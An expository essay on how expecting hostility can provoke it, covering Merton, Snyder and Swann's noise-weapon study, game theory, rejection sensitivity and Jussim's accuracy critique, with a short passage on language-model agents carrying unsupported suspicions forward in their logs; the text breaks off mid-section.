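# How expecting hostility can produce it, between people and between AI agents

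## How an expectation of hostility could bring hostility about

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false at first and leads to actions that make it true. Sociologists and psychologists have applied the idea to bank runs, schooling, medicine and racial discrimination. It also applies to hostility, because someone who expects an attack may act guarded or aggressive, and the other side may respond the same way. Some psychologists think that expecting a behavior regularly produces it, while others reply that most expectations are accurate and that people resist the false ones. A separate argument, familiar from the study of war, is that mutual fear is a reasonable response to not knowing what the other side will do. The same questions now come up for AI agents, which deal with people and with one another.

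*Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978), a laboratory study of the subject, quotes an example that the psychologist George Kelly gave in 1955. A man believes that his neighbor is hostile, meaning that the neighbor would harm him given the chance. He tests this belief by throwing rocks at the neighbor's dog. When the neighbor angrily rebukes him, the man may think he has "validated his construction of his neighbor as a hostile person".

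Throwing rocks at a neighbor's dog is a bad way to test whether the neighbor is hostile, because a friendly neighbor would shout too. If the neighbor shouts, the man who threw the rocks has learned almost nothing about what the neighbor was like beforehand.

### The four links

The man with the belief is the perceiver, and the neighbor is the target. The perceiver has an expectation and acts on it, the target responds, and the perceiver interprets the response. To show that the whole process took place, a researcher needs different evidence for each of these steps.

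To establish the role of the expectation, the researcher has to know what the perceiver believed before acting, and has to rule out that the belief came from the target's past conduct. If the neighbor had been making threats for years, those threats could explain both the man's belief and the later shouting. The cleanest solution is to assign beliefs at random, as Snyder and Swann did in a contest where players could blast each other with noise. But participants don't always accept what they are told, because people in experiments expect tricks. In a caffeine experiment that the sociologist Biggs (2011) cites in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a third of the people who were given a placebo and told so still believed they had taken caffeine. Biggs therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of a firmly held belief. This bound applies only to the strength of the effect,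 since an experimenter who supplies the false beliefs can't also find out how common they are in ordinary life.

To show that expecting hostility causes the perceiver to act with hostility, the evidence has to show that perceivers with different beliefs treat similar targets differently because of those beliefs. A single man who expects hostility and acts with hostility isn't enough, because he might throw rocks over a neighbor's dog that barks all night, and call the neighbor hostile afterwards to excuse himself. An expectation of hostility could also make the perceiver friendlier. Someone who expects a cold reception may be extra warm to try to prevent it, which psychologists call compensation, and then the process stops before the target has anything hostile to respond to.

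Snyder and Swann add that one can infer little from the act about how sure the perceiver was. A perceiver in doubt may treat the target "as if" he were hostile to find out whether he is, while a perceiver without doubts does the same thing simply to cope with him.

Studying the target's response requires a measure that does not rely on the perceiver's perception, and some idea of what the target would have done if treated differently. The target need not share the perceiver's belief or even know about it. Biggs separates cases in which the target comes to share the belief, such as a student who accepts a teacher's low opinion and stops studying, from cases in which the perceiver's behavior changes which actions are in the target's interest. He puts conflict in the second group, because people under attack fight back without accepting the attacker's description of them. If that is right, telling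 the target that he is really a peaceful person would do little good while the attacks continue.

In the last step, the perceiver interprets the other person's behavior. The researcher has to establish what the perceiver concluded and whether he left out his own part in that behavior. Snyder and Swann speculate that perceivers know what they believe and what they did, but miss how their actions affected the other person. This fits Kelly's man well enough, since his conclusion is about the neighbor's character and leaves out the rocks.

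The reading can then become the next expectation, so the process can repeat. The hostility escalates only if the acts become more severe from one exchange to the next. Kelly's story contains one volley of rocks and one rebuke. If the two men repeated exactly that every Sunday for ten years, the hostility would persist but not escalate. Evidence that a belief changed the man's acts, or that his acts changed the neighbor's behavior, does not show whether the hostility escalates.

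### Does the belief have to be false?

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defines it as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behavior, and this behavior makes "the originally false conception come true". Merton's illustration is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumor of insolvency spreads. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, no bank can pay everybody at once, and the bank fails. In another of his examples, closer to hostility, the representatives of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side counters the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the anticipation of war helps to create it. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

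Without the word "false" in this definition, every correct warning about an aggressive person would count as a self-fulfilling prophecy once that person attacked. But it can be hard to say whether a belief about hostility was false at the time. Biggs gives the example of police who charge an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceable before the charge, since its mood was already partly about the police. Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had shown restraint. If the crowd would have gone home, then the police's belief helped to cause the riot, whatever the crowd was really like. He therefore speaks of beliefs that are false or arbitrary, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have produced a different reality.

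Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved get the causal order wrong, thinking the belief reflects the facts when the belief produced them. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect everyone else to, and this expectation sustains itself, but Biggs does not count it because nobody is confused about why it holds. Two governments might each understand that their own weapons frighten the other, and arm anyway because neither dares to stop first. This could still lead to war, but on Biggs's definition it would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because neither government has the causal order wrong.

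In his main application of the self-fulfilling prophecy, Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be inferior, and then pointed to the results as proof. This explanation requires the belief to have caused the behavior. Biggs doubts that it did, and suspects that the belief was more of a rationalization for hatred and fear. Testing this would mean changing only the belief and seeing whether funding for the schools followed. Similarly, an aggressor who says he acted only because he expected to be attacked may be rationalizing hostility he already felt.

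### Three ways to turn out right

The crowd that fights back is an example of behavioral confirmation, in which the target comes to behave as the perceiver expected because of how the perceiver treated it. With a real crowd, this claim rests on a judgment about what would have happened under restraint, which no one can observe. A perceiver can also become convinced that he was right in two other ways, and all three feel much the same to him.

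One mechanism is perceptual confirmation, in which the perceiver sees what he expected although the target's behavior has not changed. In the standard demonstration, *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) showed Princeton undergraduates a film of a nine-year-old girl. Some saw her in a well-off suburb, with a lawyer for a father and a writer for a mother. Others saw her in a run-down city neighborhood, the daughter of a meat packer and a seamstress. Students who had only this background to go on rated her at about her grade level whichever film they had seen. Two other groups, one for each background, also watched the same tape of her answering 25 test questions. The experimenters had arranged for her to get some easy and some hard questions right and others wrong. Students who thought she was well-off placed her well above her grade level, students who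 thought she was poor placed her below it, and both groups cited the test as their evidence.

The girl on the tape could not respond to the viewers' expectations, so the whole effect came from how they judged her. The gap opened after they had seen some evidence. Her background alone made them cautious, but they found support for their expectations in her ambiguous performance. If the same holds for hostility, watching a suspected enemy do ambiguous things could strengthen the suspicion, even though such evidence should leave it unchanged. The experiment did not test this, since it concerned a child's ability and the viewers had nothing to fear from her.

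The remaining possibility is that the perceiver was simply correct. Bank runs are a good example, which somewhat weakens Merton's parable, set in the Chicago panic of 1932. Biggs reviews statistical work on American banks in the 1930s, including that panic. The banks that failed already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived, so many of the depositors who joined the runs were predicting accurately. Runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a time, and some did in the panic of 1893, but Biggs finds little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks.

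The three differ in what would have changed if the perceiver had believed something else. In behavioral confirmation, the target would have acted differently. In perceptual confirmation, only the perceiver's judgment would have been different. In an accurate prediction, the target would have acted the same way. The perceiver would say that the other side "turned out to be hostile" in all three cases, so his report is weak evidence of which one occurred. The cases can also occur together. For example, the neighbor may really be angrier than before, and the man may also hear the rebuke as worse than it is.

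### Two games

Whether expecting hostility gives a sensible person a reason to be hostile depends on what each side stands to gain. Two simple games from game theory illustrate this. In both, two players choose without knowing each other's choice, and each cares only about their own payoff.

The first is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can either stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). The payoffs can be any numbers, as long as defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Here they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell of the table lists Player A's payoff first.

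| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting in both cases, whatever it thinks of B. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

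The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. In the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch the stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Of these two games, only in the stag hunt does a self-interested player's best single move depend on what they expect the other side to do. If A expects B to hunt stag, A should hunt stag too, for 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to hunt hare, A should do the same, for 3 instead of 0. A doesn't have to be certain that B will hunt hare, since hare is still the better choice at even odds.

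Letting B see A's move before choosing shows how a belief can make itself true in the stag hunt. Suppose A wrongly expects B to desert, and so leaves to hunt a hare. B would have stayed for the stag if A had, but now does best by hunting hare too, and A can mistakenly conclude that B was never going to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma played in the same order, a self-interested B defects whatever A does, so A's expectation that B would defect was correct from the start.

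This affects how much one can learn from experiments that use the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects may expect the worst of his partner, or he may just see that defecting gives him a better result whatever his partner does. Snyder and Swann chose a different kind of contest for a related reason. Earlier work had found that competitive players lead cooperative partners to compete, but other psychologists had argued that this might be specific to the structure of the prisoner's dilemma.

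Skyrms shows that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt if the players are likely to meet again. For example, suppose each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and each player picks one of two policies: always defect, or cooperate conditionally, which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each in total, while someone who always defects against a conditional cooperator can expect 6.5. Against a player who always defects, always defecting yields 2.5 and conditional cooperation only 1.5. The best policy is therefore to match what the other player will do, so expectations matter again.

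The stag hunt is an imperfect model of hostility because a hunter who leaves for a hare lets his partner down but doesn't attack him. That is closer to guardedness than to aggression. Skyrms allows a variant in which a hare hunter does a little better if the other hunts stag than if both hunt hare, and says that it keeps the same tension between risk and mutual benefit. This variant is somewhat closer to a quarrel in which a side can gain by catching a trusting opponent off guard, though it would gain more from peace.

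### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that chooses its actions step by step using a language model, which is a program that produces continuations of text. At each step, the agent program sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, the model writes the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The record can also include the model's own remarks. If an agent buying parts for a company waits two days for an answer from a supplier's agent, the model might write that the supplier is stalling to push up the price. Unless the program removes that remark, it is part of the model's input at every later step, so an interpretation of one delay becomes an expectation that can affect any later choice. Some programs also condense a long record into a summary or save notes for another session. A summary might keep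 "the supplier negotiates in bad faith" but omit the two days of silence that were the only grounds for it. The agent would then start its next negotiation with the suspicion in its input but no evidence to check it against.

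## The case that expecting hostility produces it

People can also come to suspect someone after as little as two days of silence. Some psychologists think that a person who acts on a suspicion like this tends to bring out the hostility he feared, whatever the other person was like before. Sociologists who studied crime had the idea first. Snyder and Swann quote Frank Tannenbaum, who wrote in 1938 that the offender "becomes the thing he is described as being", because the community expects him to live up to his reputation and gives him no credit when he doesn't. They also draw on another sociologist, Erving Goffman, to describe how prejudice can provoke former prisoners and mental patients into angry reactions. Other people take the anger as a symptom of the person's disturbance, and then feel justified in treating him as dangerous.

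Snyder and Swann thought that other psychologists had largely neglected how people affect the behavior they observe in others. The usual experiment gave participants information about a stranger and studied how they interpreted it. In ordinary life, people produce much of the information they have about others, because it comes from how those others respond to them.

A false belief and two common rules of thumb are enough to start a fight, even if neither person is malicious or stupid. Snyder and Swann imagine a man who is about to compete with someone he believes to be mean. He expects his opponent to attack at the first chance. He thinks a show of force might prevent that, and that in any case it is "better to get to him before he gets to me". The opponent knows nothing of this reasoning, so he sees an unprovoked attack and follows the equally common rule that one should fight fire with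 fire.

Snyder and Swann guess that perceivers seldom plan for being wrong because it may be easier to imagine a person confirming their beliefs about him than contradicting them. A perceiver who can imagine only an attack will not prepare for anything else. According to *Construing and constructing others* (2007), a later statement of the view, perceivers can elicit the behavior they expect even if their expectations are independent of what the target is really like.

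### A contest with a noise weapon

Snyder and Swann tested this on 108 male students at the University of Minnesota, in 36 groups of three strangers. They randomly assigned one student in each group to be the target, one to be the perceiver, and one to be the newcomer, who waited in another room and would play against the target later.

The perceiver and the target sat in adjacent rooms and competed to release a telegraph key as quickly as possible after a signal. They played 24 trials and switched control of a "noise weapon" every three trials, starting with the perceiver. The weapon sounded in the other man's headphones while he tried to react, and the volume a man chose measured his hostility. There were six levels. Most people found level 1 inoffensive and level 3 distracting, and nearly everyone found level 6 irritating, though it was not painful.

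Before the contest, the perceiver read questionnaire answers that he believed were his opponent's. The experimenters had written two versions and handed them out at random. In the hostile version, the opponent loved contact sports and described himself as insensitive, cruel, aggressive and competitive. In the nonhostile version, he enjoyed poetry and sailing and described himself as kind, passive and cooperative.

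Of the 18 perceivers who expected a hostile opponent, 11 (61.1%) chose noise that averaged in the upper half of the scale, compared with 5 of the 18 (27.7%) who expected a nonhostile one. One perceiver explained afterwards that he had once had an aggressive roommate, a boxer, and "I figured this guy was like him". The labels were assigned at random, so the targets' real characters cannot explain the difference. The belief changed what the perceivers did, although seven of those who expected hostility still chose quieter noise.

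Snyder and Swann also tried to influence how the targets explained their own noise. They told half of the targets that the volume people choose depends on what type of person they are, and the other half that it depends on how the opponent uses his weapon. After the contest, each target answered leading questions that reinforced what he had heard. Then he played the newcomer, who had no information about him. The table gives the average noise the targets chose.

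| Targets' average noise (1 to 6) | Hostile label | Nonhostile label |
|---|---|---|
| Against the perceiver, noise explained as character | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| Against the perceiver, noise explained as reaction | 3.92 | 3.02 |
| Against the newcomer, noise explained as character | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| Against the newcomer, noise explained as reaction | 3.35 | 3.77 |

Targets labelled hostile used louder noise against the perceiver, by a little under one level. If the labels had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about one time in fifty. The explanation the experimenters had given the targets made no reliable difference at this stage. Snyder and Swann conclude that the targets simply reciprocated, without first deciding that they were hostile people.

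The perceivers who read the hostile questionnaire also rated their opponents as more aggressive afterwards. Snyder and Swann suspect that these men blamed their opponents' character for noise that the men themselves had provoked. But the men had also read a page on which the opponent called himself cruel, and their ratings might just repeat that description.

When the target met the newcomer, he had the weapon first, so he chose a volume before the newcomer could do anything to him. Among targets who had learned to see their noise as part of their character, those labeled hostile started louder and stayed louder than those labeled nonhostile. The newcomers also rated them as more aggressive, at 3.66 against 2.75. So newcomers with no prejudice came to agree with the false questionnaire, based on how the targets actually behaved. Among targets who had learned to see their noise as a reaction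 to their opponent, there was no reliable difference, and the small gap ran the other way. This suggests that a false label affects people's later encounters only if they accept the behavior it provoked as their own.

Snyder and Swann claim too much when they write that some of their targets "had become truly hostile persons". The targets met the newcomer in the same session, playing the same game with the same weapon, and nobody checked how they treated people the next day. The experimenters also didn't check whether the targets believed the explanations they had received, because they worried that more questions would reveal the deception and that people often can't report such beliefs accurately.

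The groups were also small, with 36 targets split among four combinations of label and explanation, or about nine in each. The finding about the perceivers depends on a difference of six men. If only two of the eleven had turned their weapon down, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

The contest also made hostility easy. Players were supposed to use the weapon cleverly to win, so a loud tone could be a tactic rather than a sign of hostility. They could turn the weapon down but couldn't put it away or talk to each other, whereas someone who expects a hostile neighbor can avoid him. Averages over a whole contest also don't show whether the noise grew from one block to the next.

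A more basic limit is that Snyder and Swann gave every perceiver in the original contest a label for the target, so there is no group of perceivers who expected nothing in particular. The targets averaged about 4.0 under the hostile label and 3.1 under the nonhostile one. The hostile label may have made them louder, the nonhostile label may have made them quieter, or both. The only hint comes from the targets who had learned to see their noise as a reaction. Against newcomers who had been given no label, they averaged 3.56, almost exactly halfway, which would mean that expecting kindness had about as much effect as expecting hostility. But those targets had already played 24 trials and now had the weapon first, so this is a poor baseline. The experiment shows that targets are louder when perceivers expect a hostile opponent than when they expect a gentle one, which is somewhat weaker than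 showing that expecting hostility produces it.

### Competitors who see competitors everywhere

The men in the noise contest got their expectations from a forged questionnaire, but outside the laboratory, some people may provoke the behavior that seems to confirm their low opinion of everyone. Kelley and Stahelski (1970) proposed this in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, based on experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. They argued that cooperative players believe some people are cooperative and others competitive, while competitive players believe everyone is competitive. Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis because the expectations form a triangle on a chart, with the cooperators' spread over the whole range and the competitors' bunched at the competitive end.

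The explanation depends on how people respond to a competitor. Suppose a competitor, who always defects, plays ten rounds against a conditional cooperator, who cooperates until his partner defects. The competitor sees one act of cooperation followed by nine defections. If two conditional cooperators meet, each sees ten acts of cooperation. Over many partners, a conditional cooperator meets both kinds of people and can tell them apart. A competitor makes the cooperative ones defect after the first round, so he rarely learns that they were willing to cooperate.

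This can't be the whole explanation, because the competitor saw his partner cooperate at first. To conclude that his partner was competitive all along, he has to forget that cooperation or dismiss it as naivety or a trick. So the hypothesis requires some perceptual confirmation as well as behavioral confirmation.

Kelley and Stahelski offered their account as an alternative to projection, the psychodynamic idea that people see their own traits in others for reasons internal to their minds. They also found the same pattern among people with authoritarian attitudes, who tended to play and think like competitors. In their explanation, personality shapes behavior, which then determines what a person learns about others. A player who competes only because he likes winning could become a cynic this way. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence that competitive acts draw competitive responses,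 and that people misread those responses, than that the expectation of hostility came first.

People may also expect competition because they judge others by themselves. Molnar and Heintz had participants choose between a fixed sum and whatever another person would decide to give them, and inferred from the choices how generous they expected that person to be. Participants underestimated others' generosity, and their predictions correlated with what they themselves chose to do. A competitor who thinks this way would expect competition before meeting anyone. Pletzer et al. (2018), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, confirms that people who care about others' outcomes expect more cooperation than people who care mainly about their own. Both this explanation and the triangle hypothesis predict that result, but they differ about cooperators, who should expect a mixture of cooperators and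 competitors if the triangle hypothesis is right, and mostly other cooperators if people just generalize from themselves.

The best-known objection is that the effect may be specific to the prisoner's dilemma. The psychologists Miller and Holmes tested this in 1975 by observing 70 female students in two conflict situations. The hypothesis held up in the one that resembled Kelley and Stahelski's game. Competitive players expected their opponents to be more alike than cooperative players did, and they dominated the cooperative players. Neither effect appeared in the other situation, which gave players a more flexible set of actions. Players' prior expectations had a pronounced effect on the interaction in the restrictive game but only a weak one in the flexible game.

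The number of options could matter so much because a player in a prisoner's dilemma who fears being cheated can protect herself only by defecting, which her partner can't tell from greed. If she could refuse to play the round, she could protect herself without hurting anyone, and her partner would learn that she was cautious rather than hostile. Expectations also depend on what is at stake. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had people play one of four prisoner's dilemmas once, with a different reward for mutual cooperation in each. Cooperation rose from 23% in the game with the lowest reward to 60% in the game with the highest, and players' expectations of each other rose with it. Expecting a stranger to defect is therefore partly a response to the situation, and is weaker evidence about the person who expects it than the triangle hypothesis implies.

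Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, noted that others had seriously questioned how widely the model applies, and that some existing data seemed to contradict its basic predictions. Their own experiment largely supported the model, but they revised it to allow that competitors also adapt to cooperators, as well as cooperators to competitors.

In *Role enactment versus typology*, Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981) challenged the idea that there are two stable types of people, cooperators and competitors. With 784 students, they examined whether competitors who agreed to play a cooperator would come to see others as cooperators do. If a competitive personality fixed a person's view of others, briefly playing a role should not change it. The results contradicted the triangle hypothesis, and the researchers concluded that people's view of others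 depends on the role they have chosen for the moment.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the personality types. But an important part of Kelley and Stahelski's argument still holds. A person who competes will meet more competition than they otherwise would, at least where the other side has no gentler way to protect itself. Bixenstine and colleagues' finding also gives some reason for hope, because someone who takes up a cooperative role may soon think better of people.

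### Expecting rejection from a partner

Experimenters can give strangers false beliefs about each other because strangers know nothing about each other. Couples have had time to learn what to expect, so studying their expectations is more realistic, but the causes of those expectations are harder to separate.

In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in close relationships*, Downey, Freitas and colleagues (1998) studied people high in rejection sensitivity, who anxiously expect rejection and respond to slight signs of it. This sensitivity may have begun as a defense, since people who have been hurt before have reason to watch for it happening again. Downey and colleagues proposed that it leads people to act in ways that make their partners reject them.

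In a field study, researchers had couples keep daily diaries and tracked whether they stayed together. Relationships were more likely to end if a partner had high rejection sensitivity. After conflicts, the partners of highly sensitive women were also more rejecting than the partners of less sensitive women. In a laboratory study, researchers observed couples discussing a conflict. Highly sensitive women behaved more negatively during the discussion, which statistically explained part of why their partners were more rejecting afterwards. The researchers found no similar conflict pattern for highly sensitive men.

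These findings cover much more of the process than the breakups alone would, because they connect a woman's real expectation to her behavior, and her behavior to her partner's response. But nobody assigned the expectations at random. A woman whose partner has been cold for months has good reason to expect rejection, and his coldness could explain both her behavior in the discussion and his own behavior after it. The relationships of men who expected rejection also ended more often, but the same process did not appear in them, so something else may have ended those relationships.

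A breakup also doesn't show that the partner did the rejecting. In a column for *Psychology Today*, the psychologist Marisa Cohen points out that the study did not explore how the relationships ended. A highly sensitive woman might have left because she was unhappy, or left first so that her partner couldn't leave her. Her expectation would then have ended the relationship without changing her partner, which would not be behavioral confirmation. Cohen still concludes that the expectations led to the end of the relationships, but the study's design doesn't justify that certainty.

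Longer studies at least establish which came first. *To Accept or Reject?* (Hafen, Spilker and colleagues, 2014) followed 180 adolescents from age 16 to 22. Those who were more sensitive to rejection at 16 were less likely to have a partner at 22, and when they had one, observers saw them behave more negatively toward that partner. By contrast, Di Domenico (2013) followed 434 adolescents for a year and found that sensitivity to rejection by a partner was linked to dissatisfaction but not to aggression, conflict or hostility.

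People who expect bad treatment from others sometimes respond without hostility. Loeb, Hessel and Allen (2016), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Adolescent Social Expectations*, followed 184 people from age 13 to 25. Those who had expected worse of their peers in early adolescence grew increasingly submissive. Submissiveness may well confirm a person's fears about friendship, but it gives others no reason to retaliate.

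### Cold interviews and unconscious stereotypes

Experimenters can avoid the problem with couples by measuring how people treat someone they hold a prejudice about, then treating randomly chosen people the same way. *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* describes two experiments that did this. In one, white interviewers met Black and white job applicants trained to behave alike. The interviewers gave the Black applicants shorter interviews, made more speech errors with them, and showed less "immediacy" (signs of closeness, such as sitting near a person).

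In the other experiment, the researchers trained the interviewers instead of the applicants, who were all white. The interviewers treated some applicants the way the Black applicants had been treated earlier, and others the way the white applicants had been. Independent judges rated the applicants who received the colder treatment as performing worse, and those applicants also seemed more nervous. Because the researchers controlled the treatment, differences between the applicants can't explain the result. This makes the experiment unusually clear evidence that one person's manner can change another's behavior. It doesn't show that the interviewers' beliefs caused their manner in the original interviews, since dislike or unease could have caused it instead. It also doesn't show that cold treatment makes people hostile, since the applicants seemed nervous rather than hostile.

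Chen and Bargh (1997), in *Nonconscious Behavioral Confirmation Processes*, claimed to produce real hostility by a similar route, without the perceiver's knowledge. They used priming, in which an incidental cue brings an idea to mind and so influences what a person does next. Their cue was subliminal, too brief for participants to notice, and it activated a stereotype of Black Americans that includes hostility. The primed participants then interacted with a partner. Compared with a control group, they rated their partners as more hostile, and outside judges also rated their partners' behavior as more hostile. Chen and Bargh's explanation is that the stereotype made the perceivers act hostile, and their partners responded in kind.

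If this is right, people can provoke hostility without forming a conscious expectation. That would make the process much harder to stop, since Snyder and Swann's perceivers could at least say what they believed and why they used loud noise. Unlike Snyder and Swann's noise contest, Chen and Bargh's experiment had a control condition without the hostile cue, so it could in principle show hostility rising above its ordinary level. But it isn't clear that the perceivers expected anything of their partners. On Chen and Bargh's account, the stereotype acts on the perceivers' own behavior, and they might be just as unpleasant to partners they thought harmless. The experiment would then be more about reciprocated hostility than about expectations.

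Many psychologists now doubt that priming of this kind works. Chen and Bargh built on experiments that Bargh, Chen and Burrows published in 1996. The most famous of these reported that students walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen and colleagues repeated that experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a further experiment, they led some of the experimenters to expect slow walking, and those experimenters' participants did walk slowly. This is itself an expectancy effect, though the expectation was held by the experimenters. That same year, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had praised this research, urged priming researchers to replicate one another's results.

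The failure to replicate the slow-walking result does not refute Chen and Bargh's hostility study, which was a different experiment. But later researchers have had trouble reproducing large effects of subliminal cues on social behavior, so the case for behavioral confirmation is safer without that study. The interview experiments and the noise contest don't depend on subliminal priming.

### Where hostile expectations come from

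Some evidence suggests that people think worse of others than they should. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants in which people consistently overestimated how much others hold the zero-sum belief that one person's gain must be another's loss. A negotiator who makes this mistake will prepare for an opponent who wants him to lose, even though the opponent may want a deal that suits both.

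Another source is hostile attribution, which means reading an ambiguous act as intended to harm. The psychologist Kenneth Dodge studied it in *Social Cognition and Children's Aggressive Behavior* (1980) by letting schoolboys believe that another boy, whom they couldn't see, had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. Aggressive and nonaggressive boys alike responded with hostility when the damage was clearly deliberate and held back when the other boy clearly meant well. But when his intention was unclear, the aggressive boys responded as if he had done it on purpose, and the others as if it had been an accident.

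Many studies have since found the same link, although it is modest. *Hostile Attribution of Intent and Aggressive Behavior* (Orobio de Castro et al., 2002) combined 41 of them and found an average correlation of 0.17 between children's tendency to see hostile intent and how aggressive they were, which means that either one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. A meta-analysis of 111 studies by Verhoef and colleagues (2019) found an association of similar strength.

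Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Dodge varied what the other boy seemed to intend, but he could not vary which participants were aggressive. The suspicion might cause the aggression, or a violent home might cause both. Aggression might also cause the suspicion, because a child who hits others gets hit back and learns to expect it. Dodge found a sign of this when he asked boys about ambiguous acts by classmates they knew. The boys were much more likely to see hostile intent if the classmate had a reputation for aggression, so a boy with that reputation may be right to expect his classmates to treat him as an enemy.

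## The case that expectations are mostly accurate and people resist false ones

An aggressive boy's classmates may also have good reason to suspect him, because many will have seen him start fights. The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that people usually expect something because the evidence points that way, and that it then happens for the reasons they had noticed. In *Teacher Expectations* (2007), he observes that social psychologists have spent decades stressing the power of expectations to create and distort reality, while educational psychologists typically stress how accurate teachers' expectations are.

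Schools became the main testing ground because of *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), a book by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson. They told teachers at a California elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had picked those pupils at random. After a year, the chosen pupils had gained about four IQ points more than the others on average, and almost all of that difference came from the two youngest grades.

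### Teachers' expectations

Many later studies measured teachers' expectations instead of manipulating them. Early in the year, researchers asked teachers how well they expected each pupil to do and collected the pupils' earlier grades and test scores. They then compared both with the pupils' results at the end of the year. Teachers usually predict those results well. To find out why, researchers compare pupils who started with similar records, such as two girls with a B average, and check whether the one the teacher expected more of finished ahead. Any difference is the estimate of the self-fulfilling effect, and the rest of the teacher's predictive success counts as accuracy.

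In the chapter *Teacher Expectations* of his book *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012), Jussim collected every study of this kind he knew of. The effects range from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Most lie between 0.10 and 0.20. The simple average is 0.17, but it falls to 0.07 when larger studies count for more.

Suppose that teachers expect a lot of half their pupils and little of the rest, and that half of all pupils do well. An effect of 0.2, read as a correlation, would mean that 60% of the favored pupils do well, compared with 40% of the rest. With an effect of 0.07, the figures would be 53.5% and 46.5%.

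The lower average is probably closer to the truth. Jussim found a correlation of −0.71 between the size of a study and the size of its effect, so the larger studies found much smaller effects. He attributes this to publication bias, because journals seldom publish studies without a significant result, and a small study gets one only if its effect is large. Snyder and Swann's noise contest had only 36 targets, so its effect may be inflated for the same reason.

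Other reviews found quite different effects. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined 345 experiments in 1978 and found an average effect of about 0.33 on the same scale. Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review found about 0.05. Much of the gap arises because Rosenthal and Rubin pooled many kinds of experiment, while Raudenbush included only those in which researchers gave teachers false information and then measured the pupils' IQ. He also found that the false information made almost no difference when teachers had already known their pupils for more than about two weeks.

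Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of this research. They conclude that the effects do not accumulate much over time or from one teacher to the next, and may be more likely to fade. This makes sense in a school, where a pupil gets a new teacher every year. Each teacher sees the pupil's work for herself, and her mistakes about the pupil need not match the last teacher's.

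The method behind these estimates can make the self-fulfilling effect look too large or too small. A teacher may know something that the records leave out, such as that a girl has begun doing her homework. The calculation then wrongly attributes the effect of the homework to the teacher's belief. But earlier grades may already reflect what previous teachers expected, and the calculation counts that influence as accuracy. The method is therefore better at measuring what one teacher's belief adds in one year than the effect of low expectations throughout childhood.

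### From grades to hostility

Most of Jussim's numbers concern schoolwork, and people may judge hostility less accurately. A teacher sees homework and test papers every week, so she can find out when she has misjudged a student. But a man who believes his neighbor is hostile will probably avoid him, which leaves few chances to find out he was wrong.

Expectations can also rank people correctly while badly overstating the danger they pose. Suppose a man has three neighbors whose chances of ever attacking him are 1%, 2% and 3%, and he puts them at 30%, 40% and 50%. A study that correlated his expectations with the facts would find him very accurate because he ranked the neighbors perfectly, but he would still buy a gun because he overestimates the danger from all three. Classroom studies mostly measure whether teachers can tell stronger pupils from weaker ones, but whether someone acts defensively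 depends on how much danger he sees overall. The experiments on generosity and on zero-sum beliefs found errors in this overall level, with people on average thinking worse of others than they should have.

In his *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, Jussim extends the claim of accuracy to stereotypes, both as beliefs about groups and as a basis for expectations about individuals. He complains that psychologists have relied on "cherry-picked and unjustified stories" about error and bias, and points to failed replications of classic expectancy studies. Even if he is right about accuracy, injustice can help make a stereotype accurate. If the police have harassed the young men of one district for years, those men may be more hostile to the police than others are. An officer who expects hostility there is then correct, but earlier officers may have helped cause it. Merton made this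 complaint about people who cited the results of discrimination as proof that they had been right.

So accuracy today doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy in the past. It does count against explaining today's hostility by today's expectation alone.

### What a planted belief can show

An experimenter who assigns false descriptions at random deliberately gives perceivers inaccurate beliefs. Beliefs this baseless may be unusual outside the laboratory.

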